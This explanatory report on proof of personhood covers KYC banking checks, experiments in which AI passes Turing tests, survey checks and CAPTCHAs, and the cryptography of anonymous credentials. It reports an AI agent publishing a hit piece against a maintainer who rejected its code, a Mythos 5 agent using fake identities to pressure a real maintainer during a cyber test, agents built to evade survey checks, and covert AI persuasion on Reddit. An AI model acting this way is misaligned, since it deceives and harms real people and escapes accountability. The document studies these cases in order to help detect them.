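# Proof of personhood online: what the record of identity checks says about proving you are human

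## Human, unique or identified: what an online check can establish

Proof of personhood is any method of showing that an online account belongs to a real person, usually without showing which person. Most methods also aim to show that the person holds only one such account. In identity verification, a bank or government office uses a document, database or face match to check who somebody legally is. The Georgetown policy researcher Renée DiResta writes in *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* that most websites needed neither for about thirty years, because people could assume they were dealing with a human and bots were crude enough to spot. People can no longer assume this now that there are AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions online by themselves. Platforms, banks and governments are now deciding what proof to ask users for.

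A small case from February 2026 shows why "are you human?" may be the wrong thing to ask. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it stands behind it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *12th February 2026*, recounts how an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor speed improvement for a task labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh saw that the account was an AI agent and closed the proposal. The agent, called MJ Rathbun, then published an 1,100-word blog post attacking him. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice, speculated that he felt threatened, used his past contributions to argue that he was a hypocrite and presented invented details as fact.

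Nobody could work out who was running the agent, because it ran on OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers without registering. Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the episode a "social experiment". The operator had given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it was doing. Supervision consisted of messages like "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh reconstructed 59 hours of unbroken activity, with the attack eight hours in. He later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and posted the piece without instruction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

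Rathbun never hid being an AI. Its post complained that AI agents weren't welcome as contributors, so Shambaugh would have learned nothing new from a test of whether it was human. He had no person to hold responsible. Such a test also couldn't have settled the remaining 5%, because a human who wants to pass for a bot can decline to take it.

A senior reporter at the news site Ars Technica used AI while covering the affair and ended up publishing fabricated quotations from Shambaugh. The reporter apologised, the site retracted the article, and readers posted more than 1,300 comments. The reporter and the site could be held accountable because they had names and reputations to lose. "Without identity, who would we punish or know to ignore?" Shambaugh asked.

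### Five claims that are easy to run together

DiResta separates uniqueness, identity, attributes and delegation. Human presence needs its own category too, because it is all that the web's oldest checks establish.

| Claim | Question | Example of a check | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is a human here? | A CAPTCHA, the puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for machines | How many accounts the same human opens |
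| Uniqueness | Has this human already signed up? | The company World scans an iris and compares the code with all earlier ones | Who the human is |
| Identity | Which legally recognised person is this? | A bank inspects a passport | Whether the passport's owner is the one at the keyboard |
| Attribute | Does one fact hold for this person? | A yes or no to "over 18" | Whether several people share the same proof |
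| Delegation | For whom does this agent act, and within what limits? | A revocable statement that an agent may book its owner's travel | Whether the agent stays within the limits |

It's tempting to read the table as a ladder, with identity near the top and the others thrown in for free. That's wrong. A bank that knows a customer's name may happily open four accounts for her. A face check at sign-up gives no assurance about who uses the account next Tuesday. (CAPTCHAs no longer reliably establish even presence, since AI now solves many of them.)

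Delegation is the claim people most often forget. DiResta describes a group chat in which one member had given an agent access to his WhatsApp. The agent replied on his behalf, in a style noticeably unlike his, and admitted to being a bot when somebody asked. The moderator removed it. The account belonged to a real man whom his friends knew by name, so it would have passed checks on presence, uniqueness and identity. None of these checks would have revealed that software was now writing the messages, or what its owner had authorised it to do.

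A personhood credential, the proposal at the centre of the current debate, is designed to establish that its holder is unique without identifying them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a digital credential that an issuer gives to each person at most once, and that lets the holder prove to a website that they are a person without revealing anything else. The paper contrasts it with Estonia's national ID card, which citizens can use to sign contracts online but which does not try to hide who is signing. DiResta is a co-author of the paper, so her essay is not an independent endorsement of the proposal.

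### Losing count and losing track

DiResta names two ways the human-centred web breaks down. One is Sybil collapse, named after the "Sybil attack" in security, in which one actor poses as many separate users. In her account, any system that counts people, such as reviews, petitions or public consultations, stops working when one human can run a thousand convincing agents. The restaurant chain Cracker Barrel dropped a logo redesign after an online backlash, and one later analysis suggested that automated accounts had written 44.5% of the posts in the first 24 hours. Estimates varied, and plenty of real people disliked the logo too, but the company could not tell how many, which was what it needed to know.

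The other failure is attribution collapse, and her example is Rathbun. An agent may be impersonating a person, following that person's instructions, or substituting its own judgment for theirs. If outsiders can't tell which, they can't say who should be held responsible for the result.

Fixing one of these failures may not fix the other. A one-per-person anonymous credential would have let Cracker Barrel count distinct people, but it would not have identified Rathbun's operator. Adler and colleagues point out that a service could still use such a credential to keep a rule-breaker from returning without learning who they are. A public register of agents and their owners would have given Shambaugh a name, but it would not by itself stop one owner from running a thousand agents. Shambaugh in effect asked for such a register, calling for identification of AI agents, liability for operators and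 traceable ownership, all of which platforms would have to enforce.

### What banks already do

Banks, unlike websites, have decades of experience with compulsory checks on their customers. "Know your customer" (KYC) is the everyday name for duties that regulators call customer due diligence. They began with cash transactions. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to report those over $10,000, identify the people making them and keep records, according to *History of Anti-Money Laundering Laws* by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7 countries and the president of the European Commission created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) as part of a response to the drug trade (FATF, 1990). Its forty Recommendations of 1990 called on countries to make financial institutions identify customers and report suspicious transactions. In the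 United States, the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 tightened customer identification and extended anti-money-laundering programmes across the financial industry.

Suppose a bakery with two owners wants an account at an American bank. Putting together the US duties in FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* and the international standard in CFATF's *Recommendation 10* (CFATF is FATF's Caribbean counterpart), the process runs like this:

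1. **Identify.** The bank asks who the customer is. For a company, it also asks for the people behind it: anyone who owns 25% or more, and an individual who controls it.
2. **Verify.** The bank checks those answers against reliable, independent documents or data. If it can't, it must refuse the account.
3. **Assess risk.** It asks what the account is for and builds a profile of what to expect, such as card takings and payments to flour suppliers.
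4. **Monitor.** It compares what happens with the profile. A bakery that starts wiring large sums abroad every week stands out.
5. **Report.** It sends its suspicions to the authorities, and it may not tell the customer.

Only the first two steps concern identity. The rest is continuing surveillance of conduct, which depends on the bank having a name to attach the conduct to. Under a KYC rule that long predates AI agents, the bank must also verify the identity and authority of anyone who acts for the bakery. KYC does not establish uniqueness, however, because nothing in Recommendation 10 limits a customer to one account.

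### Two kinds of mistake

Every check makes both inclusion errors, which let in someone it should keep out, and exclusion errors, which keep out someone it should let in. DiResta gives an example of each. The founder of Humanity Protocol, a company that issues "Human IDs", admitted in audio leaked in 2025 that the network had verified only about one million of its roughly nine million ID holders as human. The other eight million may be human, but holding the ID is not evidence that they are. In India, failures of the biometric identity system Aadhaar have reportedly cut eligible people off from food rations.

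Making a given test stricter usually means it admits fewer fakes but refuses more real people, and the harm from these errors depends heavily on who is applying. Suppose a hypothetical check wrongly refuses 2% of real people and wrongly admits 5% of fakes. If a million real people and ten thousand fakes apply, it refuses 20,000 real people and 9,500 fakes, so about two in three of those refused are real. If a million of each apply, real people are only about 2% of those refused, but 50,000 fakes get through. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of applicants, which is very different for a website under attack by bots than for a village bank.

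### How far the banking precedent stretches

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are a useful comparison because they are old, compulsory and used on a huge scale, and because criminals have had half a century to work around them. Few other identity checks have faced opponents with so much money at stake. But KYC checks differ from a personhood credential in several important ways.

The obvious one is that KYC exists to identify people, while the credential exists to avoid doing so. Reach is another. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a proposed rule, lists eleven kinds of covered business, among them banks, casinos, insurers and dealers in precious metals. Only banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms have explicit customer due diligence duties. Any website could ask for proof of personhood. World, which has promoted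 its World ID for banking and for AI agents|

World is bringing its biometric check that a user is human to banking and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*) and to the video-call service Zoom (Knudsen, 2026, *Denne løsningen skal «bevise» at du er et menneske*).

Federal examiners also inspect a US bank's programme every 12 to 18 months and can issue cease-and-desist orders, and violations of the Bank Secrecy Act carry civil and criminal penalties. FinCEN estimates that the average bank or credit union spends about $598,700 a year on compliance. A volunteer software project has no compliance budget, and a private credential company is accountable to its users mostly through its terms of service.

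Checks as different as these can be compared on four outcomes: fraud, exclusion, privacy harm and evasion. The banking record is a better guide to some of these outcomes than to others.

The KYC record is a loose guide to how well a personhood credential would reduce fraud. The 1970 law aimed at tracing money, and banks keep watching accounts after they open, whereas a credential mostly controls who gets in. FinCEN cites an estimate that about one in five American adults may have been a victim of financial fraud or a scam. That is sobering after fifty years of KYC, but it doesn't show how many victims there would have been without it.

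Exclusion carries over more directly from banks to proof of personhood, at least where a credential's issuer relies on the same passports and driving licences. In 2023, 4.2% of US households, about 5.6 million, had no bank account. FinCEN treats that as an upper bound on the number shut out by badly designed programmes, since people also go without accounts for other reasons. Fear of penalties probably makes banks refuse doubtful customers whom a website would accept. But FATF's current standards, FATF (2012) with later amendments, have since February 2025 required countries to allow and encourage simpler measures where risk is low.

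Privacy harm covers leaks, surveillance and the reuse of data for purposes nobody agreed to. DiResta's best example is the US Social Security number, which dates from 1936 and came on a card that said it was not for identification. Federal agencies used it to identify people anyway, Congress required banks to collect it in 1970, and it became a national identifier in practice. A credential that reveals nothing leaves less data to leak, but the habit of demanding it could spread in the same way.

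The precedent fits best on evasion. A criminal who cannot pass a bank's check can pay someone who can, and DiResta expects the same kind of "mule" accounts to appear for personhood. The incentives differ a little. Unlike someone who lends a bank account, someone who lends an anonymous credential doesn't leave a name for the police to find. But they have only one credential to lend from each issuer, whereas a bank customer can open another account.

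## Experiments on telling AI agents from people

A website needs proof of personhood only if it can't tell people from AI agents in an easier way, such as by reading what they write or watching how they type. Researchers have tested such methods by having AI systems try to pass as human and counting how often judges, puzzles or software detected them.

### Five minutes of conversation

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge types messages to two hidden partners, a person and a machine, and has to say which is the person. For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. Judges chatted with both partners at once, on a split screen, for up to five minutes. The analysis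 covers 1,023 games.

Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. Blind guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.5 got this result when instructed to play a chill, slightly nerdy 19-year-old who writes very short replies and never ends a sentence with a full stop. When it was told only to seem human, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they weren't choosing at random. The need for a persona offers little protection, since anyone running a fake account can write one in a few minutes.

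Most judges made small talk, which worked poorly. The more accurate ones said something bizarre to see what happened, or typed a stock phrase for derailing chatbots, such as "ignore all previous instructions". Knowing a lot about AI didn't reliably help, although in Jones and Bergen's earlier public test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), judges who knew more about language models or had played more games did better.

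Judges also mistake real people for AI. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), each judge talked with one partner at a time. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and correctly judged real people to be human only 67% of the time. A website that relied on judges like these would turn away about one in three real visitors.

Voice gives people a few more clues. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a Turing test on spoken dialogue, human judges were right 73% of the time. Nine AI models tested as judges averaged 45%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 63%, and several labelled nearly every conversation as human. These were general-purpose models, so a purpose-built voice detector might do better. None of these experiments put a synthetic face on a live call, so it is harder to draw conclusions about video, though criminals do use deepfakes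 to pass identity verification.

GPT-4.5 dates from February 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The 73% is probably a floor.

### Paid survey takers

Online surveys are a good test bed because they pay strangers for answers and already have many ways to catch cheats. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent to get past these checks. The agent, described in his 2025 paper *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a prompt of about 500 words. For each run it received an invented age, income, education and home state, and it remembered its earlier answers. It moved the mouse in human-like ways and typed letter by letter, with typos.

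Westwood gave an AI agent 20 standard attention checks, 300 times each, and it failed 10 of the 6,000 trials. He also tried "reverse shibboleths", which are tasks that AI finds easy and almost no person can do, such as reciting the US Constitution exactly. The agent declined 97.7% of them. One question had instructions for humans to type 17 and for language models to type the first digits of pi. The agent typed 17 every time.

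Westwood then calculated how planted answers could affect an election poll. Seven national polls in the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign had about 1,600 respondents each, and between 10 and 52 planted answers would have changed which candidate led. He did not test this by getting his agent into a real polling panel.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that passing checks on one isolated survey is much easier than opening an account with a panel company, building up a believable history and staying unnoticed while the company compares devices and behaviour across surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld his code. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their first objection is still a good one, because an attacker needs accounts before convincing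 answers are of any use.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) first tried their detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person, a step most studies of this kind skip. Some of the 12 tests caught almost no AI and others flagged more than 16% of the real humans, but five worked. Only 2.4% of the verified humans failed any of those five, while three commercial AI agents with simple instructions failed every time. Agents running on their own with an improved version of Westwood's prompt also failed every time, but this isn't a clean refutation of his work because it reused his instructions and not his whole system.

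The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms. The share of respondents who failed ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from the in-person group's. A failure doesn't prove that a respondent is an AI agent, because people also paste text and look up answers.

A second 2026 study, funded by Prolific, found the same pattern but different rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. In an earlier trial, Prolific's detector had correctly classified all 125 AI-completed surveys and all 124 human ones, but Westwood pointed out that outsiders can't check the detector. The study's lead author thinks the flagged MTurk answers were too bad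 to come from a modern chatbot and probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Some suspected bots are people. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Leib Litman describes people abroad with little English who fill in surveys for money, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale.

The five tests that worked for Zhang and colleagues detected things AI does differently from people, rather than things it can't do. The most effective one measured typing speed, rhythm, number of keystrokes, and odd patterns of pasting. Two others hid instructions in transparent text that software reads and people don't see.

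Zhang and colleagues asked one expert to build an agent with full knowledge of their tests and as many practice runs as needed, and they never detected the finished version. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1. The researchers reasonably conclude that nobody would do this to earn survey money. But someone who wants to sway a poll has a different budget. At $6.23 each, the 52 answers in Westwood's worst case would cost about $324, plus the cost of getting the accounts.

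Tests that tell AI agents from people don't catch a real person who asks a chatbot for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific, which advertises that it checks its participants' identities. In the study, 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some of that copying may have been innocent.

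### CAPTCHAs

AI agents have quickly become better at solving CAPTCHAs. In May 2025, *Open CaptchaWorld* tested agents on 20 kinds of modern puzzle. People solved 93.3%, and every agent solved far fewer. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could solve every example of a common "select the animal" puzzle and 80 to 90% of examples of a harder one involving a bingo grid.

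Liu and colleagues responded by designing 27 new kinds of puzzle around things agents still did badly, such as keeping count across several steps or piecing together a shape that appears only through movement. People solved nearly all of them, and agents solved fewer than one in ten. In one jigsaw-like puzzle, the agent looked at the right part of the page but clicked Submit without dragging the piece. The gap is large, but the same paper describes how distorted text gave way to image recognition and then to logic puzzles, each of which was supposed to be beyond machines. There's no strong reason to expect this gap to last longer.

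Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle may hold up better than making the puzzle harder. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on clean pages, solving 90% of the puzzles, including all of those with distorted text. On the eight kinds where the researchers could also check that the clicks and drags made sense, its score fell from 88% to 24% when they required this. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under this rule, at 45%.

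Even 24% is not very reassuring, though, because websites usually let people try again. If each attempt is independent, an agent that succeeds 24% of the time has about a 93% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries. (Real sites can block repeated failures, and they use other signals that this simulated benchmark leaves out.)

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also got past four CAPTCHAs on the live web while registering accounts with six internet services, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

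### When nobody knows there is a test

GPT-5.6 Sol was taking part in a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Another model's behaviour in the same exercise was more alarming. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5.

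In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed harmful code to a public software project, then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's real maintainer to accept it. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI cautions that these were a few events under unusual conditions.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) reports on simulated replays of the scenario, which bear on whether the agent knew that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

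This was a small Sybil attack, in which a single agent posed as several people, whereas Shambaugh, the maintainer in the matplotlib case, knew he was dealing with an AI. The Sybil attack failed because somebody read the code. A maintainer who judged the change by how many people vouched for it would have been misled.

In the other large field test, which was deliberate, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that change their mind. The accounts posted more than a thousand comments and posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. BGR (2025) adds that the AI tailored its arguments to each user's posting history.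 According to iAfrica, the researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones and that users never suggested AI might have written them.

The ethical objections are serious. Nobody on the forum had consented, and the researchers' instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had. The forum also bans undisclosed AI. The university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the principal investigator received a warning. The researchers argued that the study's benefits outweighed its risks, but decided not to publish it.

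The moderators argued that the deception was unnecessary because OpenAI had run experiments with the forum's data without using unwitting people, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). That approach works for measuring persuasion, but it couldn't show whether forum members would spot impostors, because asking for consent tells people what to look for. Still, the Zurich evidence on detection is thin. It comes from an unpublished draft, and a lack of complaints doesn't show how many users detected the AI comments. Some users may have had suspicions and kept quiet, and most had no reason to wonder whether they were talking to a bot on a forum that bans them.

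### Is half the internet bots?

The popular claim that more than half of web traffic is now automated comes from Thales' *Bad Bot Report* (2026). Thales, a security company that sells protection against bots, counted 53% of the web traffic it observed in 2025 as automated, with 40% from "bad bots" and 13% from harmless ones. The total was 51% the year before, according to *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) from Imperva, a Thales subsidiary. Positive Technologies' *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) misreports the breakdown, describing about 40% of bot traffic as malicious, but by Thales' numbers, the share is about three quarters.

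Traffic counts requests to websites, so it is a poor measure of how many users are real people. A scraper that fetches one page a second makes 86,400 requests a day, as many as 864 people who each open a hundred pages. If these were a site's only visitors, half its traffic would be automated, but only one visitor in 865 would be a bot. Much automated traffic comes from software like this, which copies pages, guesses passwords or scans for security holes and never posts a comment or answers a message.

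Bots that could pass for people account for a small part of online traffic. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises data from the security firm Human Security on more than a quadrillion online interactions in 2025. Traffic from AI agents and AI-driven browsers grew very fast that year but remained a tiny percentage of the total, and crawlers gathering training data made up 68% of AI-driven traffic. These figures don't show the share of bots in any particular comment section, which could be far higher or lower.

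### What a short conversation leaves out

Fluent chat, passed attention checks and correct CAPTCHA answers are no longer good evidence that someone is human, at least in brief encounters between strangers. The signals that still work come from how someone behaves, such as typing rhythm and mouse movement, and they work partly because few attackers have yet had a reason to fake them well.

The Turing-test results could overstate or understate the problem elsewhere. Judges in the laboratory know that one of their two partners is a machine, and their only task is to find it. Someone reading restaurant reviews has neither advantage. But the judges were lay people with five minutes and no reward for accuracy, and Jones and Bergen suggest trying longer conversations, experts and incentives. Shared background may also help. The undergraduates, who could ask about campus life, mistook GPT-4.5 for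 the human in 69% of games, compared with 76% for the Prolific workers. That difference is small, but old friends have far more to ask each other about than fellow students do.

Even a judge who was never wrong would establish only presence, not uniqueness.

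## Theory: what a personhood credential can and cannot guarantee

A personhood credential avoids the contest between AI agents and detectors. An issuer checks a person once, away from the website, and the person then shows proof of that check to any site that asks. Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't pass for a person in the physical world or get past the best cryptography. In the first week of December 2026, governments and AI companies disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, so the second assumption should be re-examined. The design would have other limits even if the cryptography were perfect.

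### Why there has to be an issuer

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), the Microsoft researcher John Douceur asked whether a network of strangers with no central authority could stop one participant from posing as many. In his model, members could test newcomers directly, for instance by setting a hard computing problem, or accept newcomers whom existing members vouched for.

Neither computing tests nor vouching works well as a way to show that each participant is a different person. A test measures resources, so an attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can pass as a hundred participants. Making the test harder shuts out the weakest honest people first. Everybody also has to take the test at the same moment, or the attacker can use one computer to pass it repeatedly. Vouching is even easier to defeat, because if three vouchers are enough to get in,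 three cheats can vouch for as many invented people as they like. Douceur concluded that without a central authority, Sybil attacks, in which one attacker poses as many participants, are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal and how well coordinated the participants are.

CAPTCHAs and five-minute chats are tests of this kind. They measure the ability to act like a human, a resource attackers can now buy from an AI company.

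A body is the one resource that everybody has in the same amount. At a "pseudonym party", people gather in many places at the same hour and each leaves with one token. Nobody can attend two at once, so the parties come close to meeting Douceur's conditions, but a worldwide system would need an enormous number of people to turn up on time. Adler and colleagues mention such parties only as one way to start a system. Otherwise, people in their design get credentials from an issuer, which could be a government, a charity or a company.

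### The rules of the design

The issuer's main duty is the credential limit: it gives each person at most one credential. To keep to it, the issuer needs a way of telling at enrolment whether somebody has been before. Adler and colleagues describe three, which an issuer can combine:

- Existing documents, such as passports or tax numbers, already come in limited numbers per person. Some carry a chip with signed data that an issuer can check. A photo of a document is much weaker evidence, because AI can produce a realistic selfie of a person holding a driving licence.
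- Biometrics compare a newcomer's iris, palm or fingerprint with those of everyone who enrolled earlier.
- A web of trust relies on existing members to vouch for new ones. It is good at showing that a person exists and bad at showing that they haven't already enrolled through a different circle of friends, which is Douceur's vouching problem in a milder form.

Credentials should also expire, or holders should have to prove from time to time that they are still the person who enrolled. Otherwise stolen and sold credentials would pile up.

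The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. Each website sees a stable pseudonym for each user, so it can recognise a returning user, but different websites see different pseudonyms for the same person. The websites and the issuer cannot link these pseudonyms, even by pooling all their data.

Adler and colleagues recommend "bounded credentials", meaning several issuers that each give one credential per person, so that anyone can get a few credentials but not hundreds. They oppose a single worldwide issuer because anyone who distrusted it would have to submit or stay out, and losing its credential would be a disaster. They also oppose letting people collect unlimited credentials, since that would do nothing against fake accounts.

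### The cryptography, step by step

Suppose Alice wants to join a forum that accepts one account per person.

1. Alice's phone picks a long random number and keeps it secret. It then computes a commitment to the secret, which works like a sealed envelope: Alice can't change what is inside, and nobody else can look in.
2. The issuer checks Alice and adds her commitment to a list of valid ones. (In some designs it signs the commitment instead.) It can note that somebody has used her passport number without noting which commitment went with it.
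3. When Alice signs up, her phone computes a tag from the secret and the forum's name, such as hash(secret, "forum"). A hash function scrambles its input into a string that nobody can feasibly unscramble. Cryptographers call the tag a nullifier.
4. The phone sends the tag along with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. Here the statement is "I know a secret whose commitment is on the issuer's list, and I computed this tag from the same secret."
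5. The forum checks the proof and looks for the tag in its records. If the tag is new, the forum stores it and opens an account. If not, this person has already signed up.

The words "from the same secret" do a lot of work. Without them, Alice could invent a fresh tag every time.

A function simple enough to compute by hand shows why this catches repeat sign-ups without letting services match their users. Each service has a number, and a user's tag is the remainder when that number, raised to the power of the user's secret, is divided by 23. The forum's number is 5 and an online shop's is 7.

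| User | Secret | Tag at the forum | Tag at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Bob | 15 | 19 | 14 |

If Alice tries to open a second forum account, her phone computes 8 again and the forum refuses. If the forum and the shop pool their records, they have the tags 8 and 19 from the forum and 4 and 14 from the shop, but the numbers alone don't show which forum tag and which shop tag belong to the same person. To find out, they would have to work backwards from the tag 8 to the secret 6. That is easy here because there are only 22 possible secrets, but real systems use numbers so long that it is supposed to be infeasible. Cryptographers call this backwards step the discrete logarithm problem.

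The same numbers can illustrate a zero-knowledge proof. Alice wants to convince the forum that she knows the secret behind her tag, 8, without revealing it. She picks a random number, 13, and sends the remainder when 5 to the power 13 is divided by 23, which is 21. The forum replies with a random challenge, 3. She answers with her random number plus the challenge times her secret, 13 + 3 × 6 = 31, which she can reduce to 9 because the remainders of powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps. The forum checks that 5 to the power 9 and 21 × 8³ leave the same remainder, which is 11.

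Without the secret, a cheat could prepare an answer to one particular challenge but couldn't know which one the forum would pick. He might guess correctly if there were only 22 possible challenges, but with realistic sizes the chance is negligible. The forum learns nothing it can use, because it could have produced a matching set of numbers itself by choosing the challenge and answer first and then calculating the opening number.

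A credential needs a bigger proof, because it also has to hide which commitment on the list is Alice's. A common method is to arrange the list as a Merkle tree, which hashes the commitments in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single "root" remains. With 18 million people on the list, a chain of 25 hashes connects each commitment to the root, and Alice's phone proves that it holds such a chain without revealing it. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (2025) sketches a version with two roots, one for valid members and one for revoked ones, so that holders can prove they are on the first list and not on the second.

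All of this protects only the credential itself. Websites can still recognise people by their browser settings or by an email address they use everywhere. If Alice enrols at 10:02 and a new forum member appears at 10:03, the issuer and the forum can together make a good guess that the member is Alice. And if only Alice and Bob have enrolled, proving that you are on the list does little to hide which of them you are.

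### Lost phones and expired secrets

Expiry can undo bans that rely on tags. If Alice's credential runs out every year and she enrols again with a fresh random secret, she gets a new tag at every service and escapes any ban on her old one. The forum can stop her keeping two accounts by making all members prove themselves again each year, but bans would still last only until the next renewal. If Alice loses her phone and the issuer kept no link between her and her commitment, it can't tell which commitment to cancel, so it has to either refuse her a replacement or let her have two credentials for a while.

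One fix is to compute the secret from something permanent, like a tax number, so that Alice always gets the same one, but a naive version of this destroys her privacy. A nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a computer that tries a million a second can compute the forum tag for each in about 17 minutes and match every member to a tax number.

*SyRA*, a design for anonymous signatures, is meant to solve this problem. Several parties act together as the issuer, turning an ordinary identity number into a key that looks random. Each user can then make at most one pseudonym per context. However, people have to trust those parties not to collude to rebuild the keys.

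### How many strangers look like you?

An issuer that relies on biometrics has to compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Suppose N people have enrolled and each comparison has a probability f of wrongly declaring a match. An honest newcomer passes all N comparisons with probability (1 − f)^N, so the issuer wrongly refuses her with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With 18 million people enrolled and f at one in a billion, that is about 1.8%.

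That is a surprisingly large number for such a good test. Early applicants are checked against a shorter list, but the system would still have wrongly turned away roughly 160,000 people while growing from zero to 18 million.

The result depends heavily on f. John Daugman, who invented the standard method of iris recognition, published the odds of a false match at different strictness settings in *How Iris Recognition Works* (2004). For faces, the US standards agency NIST often reports results at a setting that allows one false match in a million comparisons. The table applies the formula to both.

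| Test | Chance of a false match per comparison | Honest newcomers refused, 1 million enrolled | 18 million enrolled | 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, common NIST setting | 1 in 1 million | 63% | Practically all | Practically all |
| Iris, looser setting | 1 in 26 million | 3.8% | 50% | Practically all |
| Iris, stricter setting | 1 in 1.5 billion | 0.07% | 1.2% | 49% |
| Iris, very strict setting | 1 in 100 billion | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1% |

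At the NIST setting, a newcomer to a list of 18 million would match 18 strangers on average. Face recognition can check a traveller against one passport, but it can't pick out duplicates in a whole country without much stricter settings or a lot of human review. The formula also assumes that errors are spread evenly across people, but they aren't, because relatives look alike. Adler and colleagues warn that accuracy may also differ between demographic groups. Daugman's strictest figures are extrapolated from a curve he fitted to about nine million comparisons.

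A stricter matching test wrongly refuses fewer new people, but it also misses more people who come back for a second credential, because two scans of the same eye never agree perfectly. If it misses 1% of them, someone who keeps trying will get through after about a hundred attempts. Scanning both eyes and refusing only people who match on both makes false refusals extremely rare, but then a cheat needs to spoil only one of the two scans.

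This arithmetic does not apply to issuers that rely on documents. Their duplicates come from forgeries and from people who legitimately hold two documents, such as dual citizens.

### Adding people who know each other

*A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood* (Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues, 2026) combines credentials from an issuer with vouching between people. Trusted authorities issue personhood credentials, which establish that someone is unique. People who have dealt with each other in real life then issue one another "verifiable relationship credentials", which build up a reputation. The holder proves statements about both kinds of credential in zero knowledge. *Proof of Personhood in Action*, from the open-source group LF Decentralized Trust, describes a 2025 demonstration of relationship credentials that used existing digital wallets.

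Their work is more rigorous than Adler and colleagues' sketch. They define an "ideal functionality", an imaginary, perfectly honest go-between that enforces uniqueness and keeps activity in different places unlinkable, and they give efficient protocols meant to do the same job without it. This specifies exactly what the cryptography is supposed to achieve, so a gap between the protocols and the ideal would be a mathematical error that somebody could find.

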